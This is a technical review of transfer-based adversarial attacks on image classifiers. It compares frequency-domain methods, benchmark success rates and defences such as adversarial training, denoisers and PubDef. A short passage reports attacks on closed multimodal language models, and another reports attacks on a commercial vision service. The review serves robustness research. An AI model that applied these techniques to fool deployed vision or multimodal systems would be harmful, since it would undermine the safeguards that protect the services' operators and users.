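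The maps are weak evidence for this. They show which frequencies matter to a model over many images, but transfer depends on whether the models' gradients for a particular image point in similar directions. The mask alone also cannot correct a mismatch in sign between the gradients' frequency components, because all its factors are positive. Suppose the surrogate's gradient for two pixels is (3, −1) and the target's is (−1, 3). When the first pixel increases and the second decreases by the same amount, the surrogate's loss rises and the target's falls. Multiplying that component of the surrogate's gradient by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 cannot reverse its sign. The surrogate can approximate this target only if its gradient changes enough on the altered copy.

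Long and colleagues also argue mathematically that some matrix can always turn one saliency map into another, provided the first is invertible. But finding that matrix requires the target's map, which the attacker does not have. The attack uses random factors instead, and the argument gives no reason to expect them to approximate that matrix.

The better evidence for imitation is a comparison with random changes to the pixels. Long and colleagues kept the noise but removed the DCT, so that the mask multiplied each pixel by a random factor. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the frequency version's average success rate was 15.0 points higher than the pixel version's. This average includes the surrogate, so the gap on the other five networks would be 18 points if both versions fooled the surrogate equally often. Both versions average gradients over copies, so having more gradients cannot explain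 the gap.

Still, the two versions alter the image in very different ways. Multiplying each pixel by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 changes a value of 120 by 30 on average, independently of its neighbours, which covers the image with heavy grain. The frequency mask's changes have the same average squared size but are mostly smooth shifts in brightness and shading. Ordinary networks are sensitive to fine noise, so the pixel version may simply produce less useful gradients. A better comparison would adjust the two kinds of change so that they lower the surrogate's accuracy on otherwise unaltered photographs by the same amount.

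Another of their experiments tested the mask and the noise separately. Each alone improved transfer over I-FGSM, and using both worked best. The noise-only version in effect averages gradients at random points near the image, as many attacks without frequency changes do. Its success shows that part of spectrum simulation's gain does not depend on frequencies.

### How much comes from averaging

Zhang, Yao and Wang varied the number of copies from 1 to 20 and found that it strongly affected spectrum simulation but had little effect on the Diverse Inputs Method, which makes milder changes. They suggest that strong random changes make each gradient noisy and that averaging removes the noise. If averaging more gradients were useful in itself, both attacks should have improved.

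The size of the mask's effect fits this explanation. A factor between 0.5 and 1.5 has a standard deviation of 0.29. Averaging 20 independent factors reduces the standard deviation to about 0.06, so most of the direct random scaling of the gradient averages out within a single step.

VMI-FGSM's results also show that the number of gradients alone doesn't explain success. In Long and colleagues' tests, its success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower than spectrum simulation's, even though it computed one more gradient per step. How far the input is changed, and in what way, must matter too.

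However, attacks can achieve similar results without manipulating frequencies. The table gives means over the seven undefended targets in the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Main change | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | None | 34.3% |
| SIM | Scales all pixel values | 48.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | Samples nearby images | 54.6% |
| Mixed-Frequency Input | Adds high frequencies from other images | 71.3% |
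| Spectrum simulation | Adds noise and scales frequencies | 75.6% |
| PGN | Samples nearby images and penalises steep slopes | 75.7% |
| DEM | Resizes the image by several factors | 76.4% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks | 84.5% |
| OPS | Combines many changes with random perturbations | 96.5% |

Spectrum simulation more than doubled MI-FGSM's mean success rate and raised success on ViT, the hardest target for both attacks, from 14.5% to 50.7%. But PGN and DEM did just as well, and BSR and OPS did much better. Random frequency changes are an effective way to vary an image, but nothing in the benchmark suggests they are uniquely effective. The attacks also differ in how many gradients they compute.

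An attack can improve on MI-FGSM without computing more gradients. In *Adversarial Transferability Attack on Deep Neural Networks Through Spectral Coefficient Decay*, Qian, Kong and colleagues (2025) shrink the image's coefficients by a factor ψ and compute one gradient per step, which they add to the momentum sum. With three surrogates, this raised the average success rate over MI-FGSM by 4.7 to 5.6 points on six other convolutional networks and by 3.7 to 4.6 points on seven vision transformers.

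This gain may have little to do with frequencies. The notation in the published algorithm suggests that ψ is a single number. If so, multiplying every DCT coefficient by ψ is the same as multiplying every pixel by ψ, because the DCT and its inverse cancel out. With ψ = 0.8, the image (10, 6) becomes (8, 4.8). The basic attack would then compute its gradients on a dimmer image, much as SIM does with several scaled copies. An improved version of the attack raised the mean on convolutional networks by another 4.6 points with ResNet-18 as the surrogate.

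Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) also varied the number of copies in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion*. Their attack improved with more copies but levelled off above 20. Even with two copies, it outperformed BSR with 20 against three defended models. A suitable change to the image or gradient can evidently matter more than the number of copies, at least against those models.

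### Filtering without random copies

Mean-one scaling does not filter the gradient on average, so filtering probably does not explain why spectrum simulation works. It could still explain why attacks that systematically weaken one frequency band succeed. A good test of this explanation is to change the balance of frequencies in the gradient without altering the image or computing more gradients.

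*Season* comes close to such a test. It blurs the surrogate's gradient to get a low-frequency part and takes the remainder as the high-frequency part. It then normalises the two parts separately and gives each its own momentum sum. In the paper's measurements, the gradient of a ResNet-50 had 1.75 times as much energy in high frequencies as in low ones, while the ratio for a ViT was 0.88. Normalising the parts separately gives low frequencies more influence than they have in the ResNet's gradient, which could help transfer.

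Splitting the gradient on its own raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 29.9% to 33.9% on ViT, but only from 89.5% to 89.7% on ResNet-101. This suggests that filtering helps modestly when the surrogate and target rely on different frequencies. However, the attack also takes the sign of each part separately, so the improvement may not come entirely from the new balance of frequencies.

The full attack limits high-frequency changes on the most important parts of the image and removes the component of the high-frequency perturbation that points along the low-frequency one. Adding it to eight existing attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, raised average success by 6.6 points. Three attacks accounted for most of that increase, gaining 8.4 to 16.0 points.

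A second test covered five surrogates, two budgets and two of the eight attacks. The method's effect ranged from a 0.6-point loss to a 3.6-point gain, and the average was a 1.1-point gain. The 6.6-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much the method adds to an arbitrary attack.

A cleaner test of filtering would compare two forms of dropout within the same band, one that leaves the surviving coefficients unchanged and one that divides them by 1 − p. The second form multiplies each coefficient by a factor that averages one, so it alters the copies at random without damping the gradient on average. If both forms transferred equally well, filtering could not be the main reason that dropout works.

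### Conflicting advice about frequency bands

Recent papers give conflicting advice about which frequencies an attack should alter. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Frequency-Consistent Regularization* (2026) warns against depending on one pattern of frequencies. At each step, its attack creates several versions of the image that preserve low frequencies over randomly chosen ranges, then optimises the perturbation across them. If each version discards everything above its cut-off, the method acts as a gradual low-pass filter. For instance, with cut-offs spread evenly over the upper half of the spectrum, a coefficient three-quarters of the way up survives in half of the versions. The attack improved transfer to both ordinary and adversarially trained targets, often with larger gains on the adversarially trained ones.

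In *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Samples through Frequency-Domain Attenuation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend the opposite, weakening the image's low frequencies, because they argue that attacks depend too much on them. Their method increased the success of existing attacks by about 1.53% to 8.68%.

The two-pixel example shows that these methods can push a perturbation in opposite directions. With a surrogate gradient of (3, −1), keeping only the low frequency gives (1, 1), which raises both pixels. Halving the low frequency gives (2.5, −1.5), which still lowers the second pixel. This calculation assumes that the gradient does not change, but weakening low frequencies also makes large shapes fainter, which could make the surrogate rely more on other features.

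Zheng and colleagues' attack is harder to classify. It adds noise intended to be strongest at high frequencies, then scales the spectrum at random. However, the published formula weights the noise by pixel position before the Fourier transform. Unless the code differs, this makes the noise stronger towards the lower right of the image and leaves it spread across all frequencies.

After computing the gradient, the same attack combines it with four progressively blurred and shrunken versions. The coarsest has about 2.4 times the weight of the original, so this stage favours low frequencies. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the complete attack averaged a 68.1% success rate on eight defended models, compared with 34.1% for spectrum simulation. Each of its two main parts also beat MI-FGSM on its own. Its lead over spectrum simulation does not show that high-frequency changes are better, because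 it also combined gradients, used noise twice as strong and drew scaling factors from a wider range.

Some of the conflict disappears when we compare what each method changes with its likely effect on the gradient. The last column follows from the mask calculation or from how the method processes the gradient, and doesn't account for changes in the surrogate's gradient between copies.

| Work | Main change | Likely effect on the gradient |
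|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yao and Wang | Drop or shrink high frequencies in the image | Weakens high frequencies |
| Long and colleagues | Scale all frequencies at random | No average change in balance |
| Qian and colleagues | Shrink all frequencies | No change in balance if ψ is one number |
| Zheng and colleagues | Add noise and smooth the gradient | Weakens high frequencies |
| *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Frequency-Consistent Regularization* | Preserve low frequencies in varied copies | Weakens high frequencies |
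| Peng and colleagues | Weaken low frequencies in the image | Weakens low frequencies |
| *Season* | Normalise the two bands separately | Strengthens low frequencies with a ResNet-50 surrogate |

Attacks that seem to emphasise high frequencies can therefore produce smoother perturbations. Low-frequency attenuation is the exception, but it could still suit some undefended targets, since earlier experiments found that low-frequency perturbations help mainly against adversarially trained models. A direct comparison would need to test both approaches on the same surrogates and targets.

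Frequency methods are also used against multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested FRA-Attack on commercial models whose internals are not public. Across 1,000 pairs of source and target images, it outperformed the other attacks on every closed model tested, including versions that reason before answering. Its lead was largest on Anthropic's models and smaller on OpenAI's and Google's. It also came first on five of six open models with different kinds of image encoder. The results extend frequency-based transfer well beyond ImageNet classifiers, but comparing complete attacks cannot show how much of the lead comes from the treatment of frequencies.

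## Transfer attacks against defended models

Published success rates for transfer attacks on defended image classifiers range from almost zero to more than 95%. The rate depends on the attack, how the defence works, whether the attack must produce a specific wrong label, and how many unaltered images the defended model misclassifies. Some researchers take the high rates as proof that current defences fail, while others have taken low rates as proof that a defence works, although the second argument is weaker than it seems.

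### How each defence meets a perturbation

In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD perturbs each training batch of images to raise the network's loss, and the network learns to label the perturbed images correctly. It comes to rely less on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, so a transferred perturbation made mostly of such patterns has little effect. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. TRADES, a variant described in *DASH* (2026), changes the loss to better balance accuracy and robustness.

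Early versions of adversarial training used one-step attacks on the network being trained, so, as Dong and colleagues point out, the training examples depended on the network's own weights. The network could learn to produce misleading gradients, which weakened these attacks but left the network vulnerable to perturbations from other models. Ensemble adversarial training addresses this flaw by adding examples made on other, fixed models, which the network cannot weaken in this way.

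HGD and NRP leave the classifier alone and put a cleaning network in front of it. HGD learns from pairs of unaltered and adversarial images. With D for the denoiser and z for the classifier's logits, its training reduces

‖z(D(x′)) − z(x)‖

The cleaned image must therefore produce the same response from the classifier as the original, even if some pixels still differ. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) reports that HGD won the defence contest at the 2017 competition, where it faced more than 100 attacks. NRP also learns to clean images, but from automatically derived targets. Because denoisers learn from sample perturbations, they may miss unfamiliar kinds.

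Randomised smoothing and DiffPure both use noise to mask the perturbation. Randomised smoothing trains the classifier on noisy images, then takes its most common prediction over many noisy copies of the input. DiffPure adds noise to the input, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

Noise hides fine perturbations better than smooth ones. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 32 brightness levels. A perturbation that moves each pixel up or down by 16 in an irregular pattern is half as strong as the noise. But if a perturbation raises every pixel in an 8 by 8 block by 16, averaging over the 64 pixels cuts the noise's standard deviation to 4 and leaves the perturbation at 16.

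The February 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues fits this account. One of its attacks, TIM, is MI-FGSM with a smoothed gradient. Smoothing lowered the mean success rate on the seven undefended targets from 34.3% to 31.1%, but raised the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% on DiffPure and from 27.4% to 32.5% on randomised smoothing.

Randomised smoothing also has a mathematical guarantee, but it does not cover the usual perturbation budget. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives a share p of the noisy copies the same label, no perturbation with an L2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 1.16. The usual budget lets each value change by 16/255, and changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by that amount gives a length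 of about 24.

### From 7.8% to 95.4%

In 2017, ensemble adversarial training looked like a strong defence. Dong and colleagues attacked two Inception-v3 networks and one Inception-ResNet-v2, all trained this way. As in their other tests, the networks classified every clean image correctly.

| Surrogates and attack | Inception-v3, first version | Inception-v3, second version | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
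|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception-v3, I-FGSM | 7.5% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Ordinary Inception-v3, MI-FGSM | 15.1% | 15.2% | 7.8% |
| Six other models, I-FGSM | 18.6% | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Six other models, MI-FGSM | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |
| Six other models, momentum with an L2 budget | 59.8% | 66.5% | 56.4% |

Using six surrogates raised MI-FGSM's success on the strongest model from 7.8% to 23.3%. However, two of the six had themselves received ensemble adversarial training, and the attack took 20 steps instead of ten, so the number of surrogates may not explain the whole gain. The L2 attack could change the image by the same L2 distance as moving every pixel value by 16, but had no limit on any single pixel. Removing that limit more than doubled success on the strongest model, so part of that model's apparent robustness came from the per-pixel limit on the attacker.

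Five years later, Long and colleagues fooled nine defences 95.4% of the time on average. Their surrogates were four undefended networks: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. They combined spectral scaling with momentum, random resizing and padding, gradient smoothing, and copies of the image at several brightness scales. The table shows how the average success rate rose as they added these methods.

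| Attack | Inception-v3 alone | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, resizing and gradient smoothing | 39.0% | 72.6% |
| The same with spectral scaling | 74.7% | 92.2% |
| The same with spectral scaling and scaled copies | 79.3% | 95.4% |

Spectral scaling cut the failure rate from 61.0% to 25.3% with one surrogate, and from 27.4% to 7.8% with four. It therefore provided a benefit beyond that of using more surrogates. The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2, which had resisted most attacks in 2017, now gave a wrong label 95.2% of the time. Long and colleagues did not restrict their images to correctly classified ones, but this makes little difference when error rates are so high. Even if the models misclassified 20% of clean images, an average error rate of 95.4% under attack would mean that the attack overturned 94% of the correct answers.

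They conclude that current defences are far from providing real security. The result is strong, but the nine defences overlap. Three are ensemble-trained networks, and a fourth, a competition entry called NIPS-r3, transforms images and passes them to a group of adversarially trained networks. A fifth randomly resizes and pads the image, and Uesato and colleagues note that its competition version also used ensemble adversarial training. The other four are HGD, JPEG compression, randomised smoothing and NRP. The nine include neither DiffPure nor the adversarially trained model from the 2026 benchmark.

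Newer attacks still do much better against ensemble-trained networks than against some other defences. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports that an attack called FRO succeeded 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7% of the time against three ensemble-trained models, but only 35.8% of the time against randomised smoothing.

### The model that most attacks barely affect

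The benchmark's adversarially trained model dates from 2020. It misclassified 39.7% of I-FGSM's images, 40.6% of MI-FGSM's and 46.0% of spectrum simulation's.

The model would probably make most of those errors without any attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues do not give its error rate on unaltered images, but their results suggest it is about 38%. The least successful of about a hundred untargeted attacks scored 38.4% against this model, and most of the rest scored between 39% and 46%. Against HGD, scores ranged from 1.4% to 98.1%. If the attacks caused most of the adversarially trained model's errors, scores against it should vary far more. An error rate of about 38% on unaltered images is also plausible for such a model. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of 37.0% for another adversarially trained ImageNet model.

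Setting c to the estimated 38.4% in the earlier correction, (success rate − c) ÷ (1 − c), gives the share of correct answers that each attack made wrong. LTP, in the table below, trains a network to generate perturbations that distort a classifier's internal features.

| Attack | Mean on seven undefended targets | Adversarially trained model | Estimated share overturned | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
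| I-FGSM | 19.6% | 39.7% | 2% | 5.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 34.3% | 40.6% | 4% | 17.9% |
| Spectrum simulation | 75.6% | 46.0% | 12% | 72.9% |
| MEF | 86.7% | 47.6% | 15% | 86.7% |
| LTP | 87.5% | 41.1% | 4% | 97.3% |
| DRA | 88.2% | 70.8% | 53% | 93.2% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 60.9% | 37% | 98.1% |

If the true clean error were 35%, the shares for the first three attacks would still be low, at 7%, 9% and 17%. The contrast with HGD does not depend on the clean-error estimate. Moving from I-FGSM to spectrum simulation adds 67.0 percentage points against HGD but only 6.3 against the adversarially trained model.

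HGD blocks weak attacks, but its protection disappears as attacks get stronger. MEF's success rate against HGD equals its average against undefended targets, and LTP's is higher than its average. This is probably because HGD places a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, so any perturbation that gets through can exploit the same fragile features as in other ordinary networks. The adversarially trained model makes little use of those features, so LTP overturns only about 4% of its correct answers, even though the attack can fool most undefended networks.

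The two noise-based defences fall between these extremes. Spectrum simulation scored 36.5% against randomised smoothing and 35.0% against DiffPure. The lowest scores of any attack on them were 26.2% and 8.4%, so by the same estimate, spectrum simulation overturned about 14% and 29% of their correct answers.

NRP did worse than expected for a defence. Even I-FGSM scored 42.3% against it, more than twice its own mean on undefended targets. NRP's error on clean images cannot explain this, because another attack scored only 15.3% against it. The classifier behind NRP may resemble the ResNet-50 surrogate, which would make whatever perturbation remains after cleaning unusually effective.

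### What gets past adversarial training

Only two attacks in the benchmark scored above 51% against the adversarially trained model. OPS applies many different image operations and random perturbations while it computes gradients, so the perturbation must work under varied conditions. It had the highest score of any attack on HGD (98.1%) and DiffPure (88.9%), and scored 92.5% on NRP.

DRA changes the surrogate instead. Before the attack, it fine-tunes the surrogate to reduce

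J(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓ log p(y | x) − ∇ₓ log q(x | y)‖

where p(y | x) is the surrogate's probability for the true label, q(x | y) is the density of real images with that label, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term pushes the surrogate's input gradient towards the direction in which images of the class become more common. An attack that moves against this gradient takes the image towards regions where real examples of its class are rare. Since nobody knows q exactly, its gradient has to come from an estimate based on training images.

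DRA did no better than LTP or MEF on undefended models, where all three averaged 87% to 88%. Against the adversarially trained model, it scored 70.8%, compared with 41.1% for LTP and 47.6% for MEF, so its fine-tuning must change something that matters especially for robust targets. Fine-tuning may make the surrogate rely on the features that robust models use, which would fit Awad and colleagues' finding that robust surrogates have a very large advantage against robust targets. A simpler explanation is that DRA's perturbations are smoother, and adversarially trained models remain sensitive to low frequencies. The benchmark scores are consistent with both explanations.

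Whether OPS or DRA does better also depends on the kind of defence. DRA did better against adversarial training and randomised smoothing (85.7% to 69.4% on the latter), which both change how the classifier learns. OPS did better against HGD, NRP and DiffPure, which clean the image before classifying it. Varying the attack more seems to be enough to get through a cleaning step, while attacking a classifier trained to be robust calls for a different surrogate.

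### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks now transfer well between undefended models. In the benchmark, L2T, an attack that learns which combination of image changes to apply at each step, made the seven undefended targets output the chosen label 77.6% of the time on average. It succeeded 86.8% of the time against the HGD defence, but its success rate was 0.2% against the adversarially trained model, 0.0% against randomised smoothing, 2.7% against NRP and 2.9% against DiffPure.

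Nearly all the other targeted attacks also failed against these four defences. With one exception, their success rates were at most 0.4% on the adversarially trained model and randomised smoothing, and at most 2.9% on DiffPure. Clean error barely affects these figures, because a model rarely gives an unaltered image the specific wrong label the attacker chose. SVRE, an ensemble attack, reached 18.1% on NRP, although it succeeded only 9.2% of the time on ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates.

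The main exception is OPS, which scored 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, 36.3% on randomised smoothing, 48.8% on NRP and 39.1% on DiffPure. These figures are hard to believe because OPS averaged only 23.7% on the undefended models, so it would have to be much better at making defended models predict the target class than undefended ones. The scores look more like untargeted results, which count any misclassification. Spectrum simulation's untargeted scores, for example, were 46.0% on the adversarially trained model and 36.5% on randomised smoothing. The OPS figures also conflict with the conclusion of Wang, Ge and colleagues that all the targeted attacks in this group have limited effect on defences.

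The feature view may explain the general failure. To make an adversarially trained model output a chosen label, a perturbation has to add features of that class that survive small changes to the input, and an attacker using an ordinary surrogate has little reason to add them. A surrogate fine-tuned by DRA might do better, but the benchmark did not test DRA as a targeted attack.

Researchers have also tried targeted transfer on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service whose defences, if any, are not public. The service returns up to ten labels for an image, and studies usually count a success if the chosen class, or one with a similar meaning, appears anywhere among them:

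- *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), the paper that introduced RAP, reports success on 342 of 500 images with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The same attack without RAP succeeded on 232.
- *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports rates from 23% for "parachute" to 61% for "bulldog", also with a ResNet-50.
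- *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022), the paper behind DRA, includes a hamster and an arctic fox that the service labelled as corn.

The criterion is generous. The bulldog attack, for instance, could count as a success if the service returned "dog", and a label in tenth place may make no difference to an application that uses only the first. These tests show that targeted transfer can affect a real product, but their success rates are not comparable with the benchmark's, where only the top label counts.

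### What surviving a transfer attack proves

A transfer attack can show that a defence is weak, but its failure does not show that the defence is strong. Uesato and colleagues express this with two quantities. The first is the true adversarial risk, which is the average loss when every image receives the worst perturbation within the budget:

L = E[ max J(x′, y) ], over all x′ within ε of x

The second, L̂, is the average loss under the attack the researchers ran. No attack can do more damage than the worst perturbation, so L̂ never exceeds L. They call the difference L − L̂ the model's obscurity to that attack. A defence can score well because few harmful perturbations exist, or because they exist and the attack did not find them.

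To measure this gap, Uesato and colleagues attacked several published defences more directly. The original evaluation of HGD had used adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier. They instead ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier as one network. For defences containing steps without useful gradients, such as JPEG compression, they used SPSA. This method estimates the gradient by randomly shifting every pixel up or down, comparing the loss with that of the opposite shift, and averaging many such comparisons.

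| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy in the original type of test | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | no lower with SPSA |

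HGD kept 75% accuracy under transfer attack but fell to 0% under direct attack, even though the budget was only an eighth of the usual one. The transferred examples failed because they were crafted on a surrogate without a denoiser, and the attack did nothing to help them survive one. Later benchmark results support this explanation, since attack success rates against HGD rose from 5.9% to 98.1% as transfer attacks improved, which could happen only if perturbations that fool HGD had existed all along.

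Adversarial training was a much stronger defense. The network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA, and it withstood PGD but not SPSA on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence far from conclusive, but it agrees with the benchmark, where adversarial training also resisted most of the stronger transfer attacks.

Transfer tests can still provide strong evidence if the surrogate is optimised to resemble the defended model, since attacks on it should find many of the same weaknesses. In 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues applied this idea to purification defences by including DDIM, a diffusion-based purifier, in the surrogate, so that the attack had to work through a cleaning step. The purifiers they tested all gave real protection against ordinary PGD, but an attack built on DDIM transferred to all of them at a budget of 4/255. It needed about as much computation per image as other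 attacks designed for purifiers. Keeping the exact purifier secret therefore offers limited protection if attackers can obtain a similar one.

*MAPE* (2026) introduces a denoiser that learns to remove perturbations from several sources and can protect different classifiers without retraining. It was tested on a VGG-19 and a ViT, using adversarial examples made on a ShuffleNet and a ResNet. Good results on these tests show that the defence generalises to new classifiers, but they don't show how well it would work against an attacker who computes gradients through the denoiser or a similar one. New denoisers need to be tested against that kind of attacker too.

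### Defending against public surrogates only

Sitawarin and colleagues ask which attacks the owner of a private model most needs to stop. They focus on attacks built on models anyone can download, because secret weights and query limits do not stop transfer. They assume an attacker who has full access to every public model for the task, but who cannot train or fine-tune a network or send the many queries a trial-and-error attack requires.

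Their defence, PubDef, trains a classifier on ordinary images and on adversarial examples made in advance from a few public models:

J(f; x, y) + Σ πᵢ · J(f; xᵢ, y)

Here f is the new classifier, xᵢ is the version of the image perturbed by attack i, and πᵢ is that attack's weight. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the examples do not depend on the network being trained, so the researchers can make them once and reuse them. This roughly halves the computation for a 50-epoch run.

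They sort the public models by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training with a per-pixel budget, adversarial training with an L2 budget, and training to resist corruption such as blur. They choose one model from each group, except on ImageNet, where they use only three groups because few public models have L2 training. To test the defense, they combine 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms and record accuracy under the most successful of the 264 combinations.

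| ImageNet model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model of the same design | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The paper's abstract rounds the main comparison to 62% accuracy for PubDef and 36% for the adversarially trained model. More than half of that lead existed before any attack, when PubDef was 15.6 percentage points more accurate. PubDef also lost a smaller share of its correct answers to the strongest attack, about 20% compared with about 43% for the other model.

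PubDef had trained on only three of the 264 attacks. Its accuracy was 70.6% against those three and at most 7.6 points lower against the others. Sitawarin and colleagues infer that transferable perturbations share a simple underlying structure, an idea similar to Tramèr and colleagues' shared subspaces. On CIFAR-10, they measured average cosines of 0.23 to 0.24 between perturbations from adversarially trained models. That is high for vectors with thousands of entries, though perturbations from ordinary models were less alike.

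They also attacked the CIFAR-10 version with three ensembles of four public models. Surprisingly, the best ensemble attack was weaker than the best single-surrogate attack, leaving 91.7% accuracy compared with 88.6%, although ensembles usually strengthen attacks considerably. Perhaps training on one model from each group had already taught the classifier to resist what the groups have in common. The researchers left more advanced ensemble attacks for later work, and their tests predate OPS.

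On its own, PubDef gives little protection against attacks outside its assumptions. A white-box PGD attack reduces its accuracy to 0%, so it is not robust by Uesato and colleagues' standard. Square, a trial-and-error attack, reduced the CIFAR-10 version's accuracy to 8.8% after 1,000 queries, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to the input, an existing defence against such queries, raised these figures to 79.8% and 78.9%, respectively.

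These results do not contradict Uesato and colleagues. Sitawarin and colleagues, who designed PubDef, accept that harmful perturbations exist and claim only that a limited attacker will seldom find them. The dispute is therefore whether real attackers are that limited. Papernot and colleagues trained useful substitutes for digit classifiers with a modest number of queries, and DRA depends on fine-tuning, which PubDef's assumptions rule out. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined attacker with enough money could probably train a private surrogate. The limit also weakens over time, because any attacker can download a fine-tuned surrogate once somebody publishes it, and the defender can add it to the training set only then.

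When a company estimates its own exposure, the choice of test surrogates matters more than their number. PubDef's experiments suggest that the surrogates should differ in training method as well as in how closely they resemble the company's model internally. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the L2-trained source lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5%, and leaving out the corruption-resistant one lowered it by 31.7%. Training on all 24 public models instead of four added only about 1%. A test with many ordinary networks and no robust ones could therefore miss the attacks most likely to succeed.
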